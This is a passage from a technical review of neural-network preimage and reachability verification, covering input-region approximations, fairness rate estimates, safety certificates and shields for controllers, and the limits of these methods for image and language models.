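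They used INVPROP to compute an over-approximation of the inputs for which a familiar class scores higher than "unfamiliar", so the network provably rejects every input outside it. A single convex shape had 4.39 times the volume of the true set, partly because it had to include the space between the clusters. Splitting the square into quarters reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. Björklund and colleagues added an under-approximation, which took 6.9 seconds and covered 90 per cent of the accepted inputs. Together the two approximations divide the square into inputs the network provably accepts, inputs it provably rejects, and a narrow zone where neither is proved.

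Random samples could miss a small pocket of accepted inputs far from both clusters, but the over-approximation rules one out. A verifier could also rule out such a pocket, but only in a region chosen beforehand. The result is only a demonstration, because a network with two inputs is easy to plot and splitting the inputs becomes impractical for images. The proof also concerns only the network's answer, so it can't show that an input the network rejects is really unfamiliar.

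### Equal outcomes for two groups

In another test, Björklund and colleagues checked whether networks that predict high income do so equally often for men and women. The networks did not receive a person's sex as an input, but other inputs could reveal it indirectly. They accepted a difference of up to 0.15 between the two rates.

Some combinations of age, education and so on are much more common than others, so volume is the wrong measure for this question. Björklund and colleagues therefore gave each random sample a weight w(x) from a statistical model of the population, called a prior, and replaced the plain averages in PREMAP2 with weighted ones. The table shows the estimated rates, with a range where the lower and upper bounds differ.

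| Network | Method | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden neurons | PREMAP2 | 0.584 | 0.695 | 0.111 |
| 2 hidden neurons | ProbSpec | 0.564–0.574 | 0.678–0.688 | 0.104–0.124 |
| 15 hidden neurons | PREMAP2 | 0.511–0.532 | 0.669–0.685 | 0.137–0.174 |
| 15 hidden neurons | ProbSpec | 0.464–0.554 | 0.633–0.708 | 0.079–0.244 |

Björklund and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the larger network always exceeds the limit of 0.15, since the difference could be as small as 0.137. In ten minutes, PREMAP2 narrowed the range much more than ProbSpec did, but neither method showed whether the network always exceeds the limit.

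Ordinary sampling would probably have settled it. The prior is a Bayesian network, so a program can draw artificial people from it directly. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, the difference between the rates would have a standard error of about 0.002. A preimage would be more useful for finding which combinations of inputs produce the difference, but Björklund and colleagues do not report this analysis.

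### Working backwards from an obstacle

Backward reachability starts with states that a system must avoid and finds the earlier states that lead to them. Kotha and colleagues tested this on a simple vehicle with a position p and a velocity v. At each step a small network chooses an acceleration u, and the state changes to

p′ = p + v + 0.5u and v′ = v + u.

The states to avoid have a position between 4.5 and 5 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. To go several steps back, INVPROP treats several copies of the network and the equations of motion as one deeper network. For ten steps, this deeper network has 21 layers.

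At ten steps, an earlier method called ReBreach-LP gave an over-approximation about 4,000 times as large as the true set, after 43 seconds. Such a result would rule out a great many safe starting states. INVPROP took 18 seconds, and its set was only 1.46 times as large as the true one. On a drone model with six state variables, Kotha and colleagues report a set 257 times smaller than the best earlier result, in about a third of the time. (The volumes they list imply a factor ten times larger.)

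A random test could easily miss a few dangerous starting states, while an over-approximation contains them all. Engineers can also compare one over-approximation with any number of sets of starting states, whereas a verifier would need a new proof for each set. However, the guarantee depends on the equations of motion, and both of these tests use linear equations without wind or sensor error.

### Training a safety certificate

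A controller may have to keep a system safe indefinitely, not only for ten steps. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit it, but at 50 kilometres an hour it soon will. A safety certificate marks out a region that excludes such states. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a small network V as the certificate, and the region contains every state x with V(x) ≤ 0. Each state in the region must meet two conditions:

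- The state itself is safe.
- The next state, F(x), is also in the region, so V(F(x)) ≤ 0.

If both conditions hold everywhere in the region, a system that starts there stays safe at every later step.

An earlier method by Yang and colleagues trains V by using gradient search to find states that break a condition. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier checks the whole region. But gradient search can miss violations far from where it starts, and the program then runs the slow verifier too early and has to return to training.

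Clement and colleagues instead look for whole regions of violations. The violations form a preimage, which the method approximates with boxes from decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does. The program draws new states from these boxes, checks each one, and trains V on those that break a condition. A box that contains some good states therefore wastes a little time but can't corrupt the training. The boxes have only a probabilistic guarantee, so the exact verifier still has to provide the final proof.

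The table shows how much of the truly safe starting region the certificates covered and the total time, averaged over three random starts.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search | Regions of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer car | 4 | No certificate in 150 minutes | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
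| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

According to the abstract, the certified regions were larger on every task, but the Cart Pole region was slightly smaller. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved edges of its violation regions, which boxes fit poorly. The gains in coverage were tiny on the pendulum and the unicycle and large on the robot arm. On the robot arm, training with the boxes produced a certificate in about 2,100 rounds, while training with uniform random sampling failed to produce one in 5,000. This result is the best evidence so far that knowing where a network fails can help improve it.

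Clement and colleagues then used the car's certificate as a shield. Before the car carries out a steering command, the shield predicts the next state, and a backup controller takes over if that state is outside the certified region. The original controller collided in all five simulated runs with obstacles, compared with none for the shielded controller. With the shield, a physical model car also drove around six obstacles on a track it had not seen before.

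Five runs without a collision are weak evidence, since they are consistent with a collision rate of up to 45 per cent. The proof covers the backup controller, but that controller collided in four of five runs when used alone, so the runs can't all have met the proof's assumptions. The proof treats the free space on either side of the car as constant and relies on an approximate model of its motion, while the simulation included obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay.

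### Volume and probability

Most of these results measure a region by its volume, which treats every input in it as equally likely, but real inputs are rarely spread so evenly. Almost all of the volume of an image space is noise, and a controller may spend nearly all its time in a small part of its permitted range. A region that fills 90 per cent of the volume could therefore contain almost any share of the inputs that a system will receive.

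The weights in the income test are one answer to this objection, but they make the estimates less reliable. If a few samples have most of the weight, the others hardly count. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single sample has nearly all the weight. For women in the larger income network, it was 3.8 per cent of the actual sample size, even after Björklund and colleagues had narrowed the input ranges to avoid a much lower figure. With 10,000 samples, the effective size would be about 380, and an estimated share near one half would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. An error that large can make it unclear whether the difference is above or below the 0.15 limit.

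The loss of effective sample size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the inputs are independent, the weights for each one alone would preserve 90 per cent of the sample size, and the total weight is their product. With 108 inputs, it then takes almost 90,000 samples to get one effective sample. Björklund and colleagues avoided this problem in a patch test by using a very mild prior, which only reduced the weight of pixels brighter than any in a dark photograph. The effective sample size was then at least 30 per cent of the number of samples, but a realistic model of stickers would have to be far more selective.

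A simpler solution, where real inputs are available, is to collect them and count how many fall inside the polytopes. The proof about each polytope holds for any distribution of inputs, so only the measurement of coverage has to change.

### Descriptions too long to read

An exact or nearly exact region can be harder to understand than the network. For an 8×7-pixel patch in the corner of an MNIST digit, Zhang and colleagues obtained 954 polytopes that covered only 21 per cent of the preimage. Each polytope needs at least nine inequalities, one for each other digit, and each inequality has 56 coefficients and a constant. Describing all 954 therefore takes about 490,000 numbers, while the network has fewer than 130,000 weights.

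A program can use these numbers without anyone having to read them. It can test whether a polytope overlaps a dangerous set or contains a given box, and such tests are much easier with linear inequalities than with the original network. The control applications use their regions this way.

People can also analyse a smaller part of the problem, such as a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The exact slices of the aircraft network's input space revealed odd advice because distance and direction mean something to a pilot. A map of patch positions is readable for a similar reason. When a network has only one or two inputs, the description of a preimage can be very short, like the two intervals that Forets and Schilling found for their network that imitates a parabola. But a slice gives no information about the inputs outside it, and a polytope over hundreds of pixel values has no obvious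 meaning.

### Knowing what the region should be

A description of a decision region can't reveal an error unless someone knows which inputs ought to be in it. Control tasks usually provide a standard for judging this, such as that two aircraft must not collide or that a lander must slow down before it reaches the ground. The income test also has a standard, but it applies to rates for whole groups and doesn't determine the right answer for any one person.

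For photographs, the only general standard for the right label is human judgement of individual images. Researchers avoid judging every image by assuming that the right label stays the same when an image is changed slightly or a small patch covers part of it. Even a patch can break this assumption. Björklund and colleagues found that one network was most sensitive near the "5" on a speed-limit sign, because other signs differ only in that digit. If the patch hides enough of the digit, a person might not be able to read the limit either, and the original label would no longer be clearly right.

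Forets and Schilling suggest computing the preimage before writing a specification, then having an expert examine it as a possible specification. This can expose behaviour that nobody thought to test. They also proved that their parabola network never gives a negative output by showing that the preimage of the negative numbers is empty. But a specification taken from a network includes the network's mistakes, so the expert still needs some independent knowledge of the task. This is easy for a function of one variable, but it is hard to see what the expert would examine when the preimage is a region in the space of all photographs.

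### Large networks and text

*When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, notes that exact backward methods work only for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply computed values together and apply softmax between layers, so their preimages need not be unions of polytopes. Methods based on linear bounds could in principle handle these operations, but Björklund and colleagues list transformers and larger convolutional networks as future work.

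Their convolutional network for traffic signs has about 34,000 ReLU neurons, and no more than 108 of its inputs varied at a time. Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP to a much larger network, an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but they used it only to help with yes-or-no proofs, and nobody obtained a description of the detector's preimages. To prove that an image is stable, a verifier can restrict its bounds to inputs that would get a wrong answer and then show that there are none. Of 116 harder questions about this detector, α,β-CROWN solved 48 without INVPROP and six more with it.

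A different approach is to replace the function with a simpler one whose preimages are easy to describe. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves a guarantee for such replacements. If the simple function F differs from the original f by at most e everywhere, then

{x : f(x) ≤ g − e} ⊆ {x : F(x) ≤ g} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≤ g + e}.

The preimage of F therefore lies between two preimages of f, and the gap closes as e shrinks. But e is hard to establish over the whole domain, because the theory relates e to how densely a set of chosen centres covers the domain, and the number of centres needed for a given density grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

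Text creates a further problem because it is discrete. If each of 20 words in a sentence has three acceptable versions, there are about 3.5 billion variants, but they are separate points with no volume. A polytope could fill most of one of the boxes around sentences described earlier and still contain none of the actual sentences. Coverage would have to be measured as a share of sentences instead of a share of volume.

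Researchers are still working on proofs for transformers, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues take an approach better suited to discrete inputs. They formally link transformers to weighted automata, which read a sequence of symbols and give it a number, and which computer scientists already have tools to analyse. Agarwal and colleagues also describe computational obstacles, and say that existing verification of language models relies mainly on probing and testing. Preimage methods currently offer nothing that an engineer could use for the leading language models, which have billions of parameters.

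### Stable training and run-time checks

Given these limits, it is reasonable to argue that researchers should work on making networks stable instead. Computing a preimage does not make a network more stable, whereas adversarial training does, and it works on networks far larger than any preimage method can handle. Björklund and colleagues mention two defences specific to patches: networks in which each part processes only a small area of the image, so that a patch can affect few parts, and systems that mask suspicious pixels.

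The case for better training is strong for image classifiers, but training does not remove every failure. The best CIFAR-10 network in the earlier survey still lost about a fifth of its correct answers under attack. Small receptive areas lower accuracy on ordinary images, and certified training takes a lot of computation. Region analysis can show where the remaining failures are, at least in a small network, and Clement and colleagues' robot-arm result suggests that this information can make the next round of training more effective.

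Another alternative is to check each input or output while the system is running. For one exact input, a stored preimage is useless, because running the network once shows whether the output is in the chosen set. It becomes useful when a sensor measures the state with an error of up to ε in each coordinate. If a polytope's inequalities have the form a·x + b ≥ 0, the whole range of possible states lies inside it when

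a·x + b ≥ ε‖a‖₁

for every inequality. This takes a few multiplications and proves that the measurement error can't change the action. If the test fails, the system can slow down, take another measurement or hand over to a person.

A check on the output also needs a safe alternative. The racing car's shield can override a steering command only because a proof identifies the states from which the backup controller can keep the car safe, provided the model of the car is accurate. Without that proof, the shield would have no sound rule for when to intervene and might hand over to the backup too late to avoid a collision.
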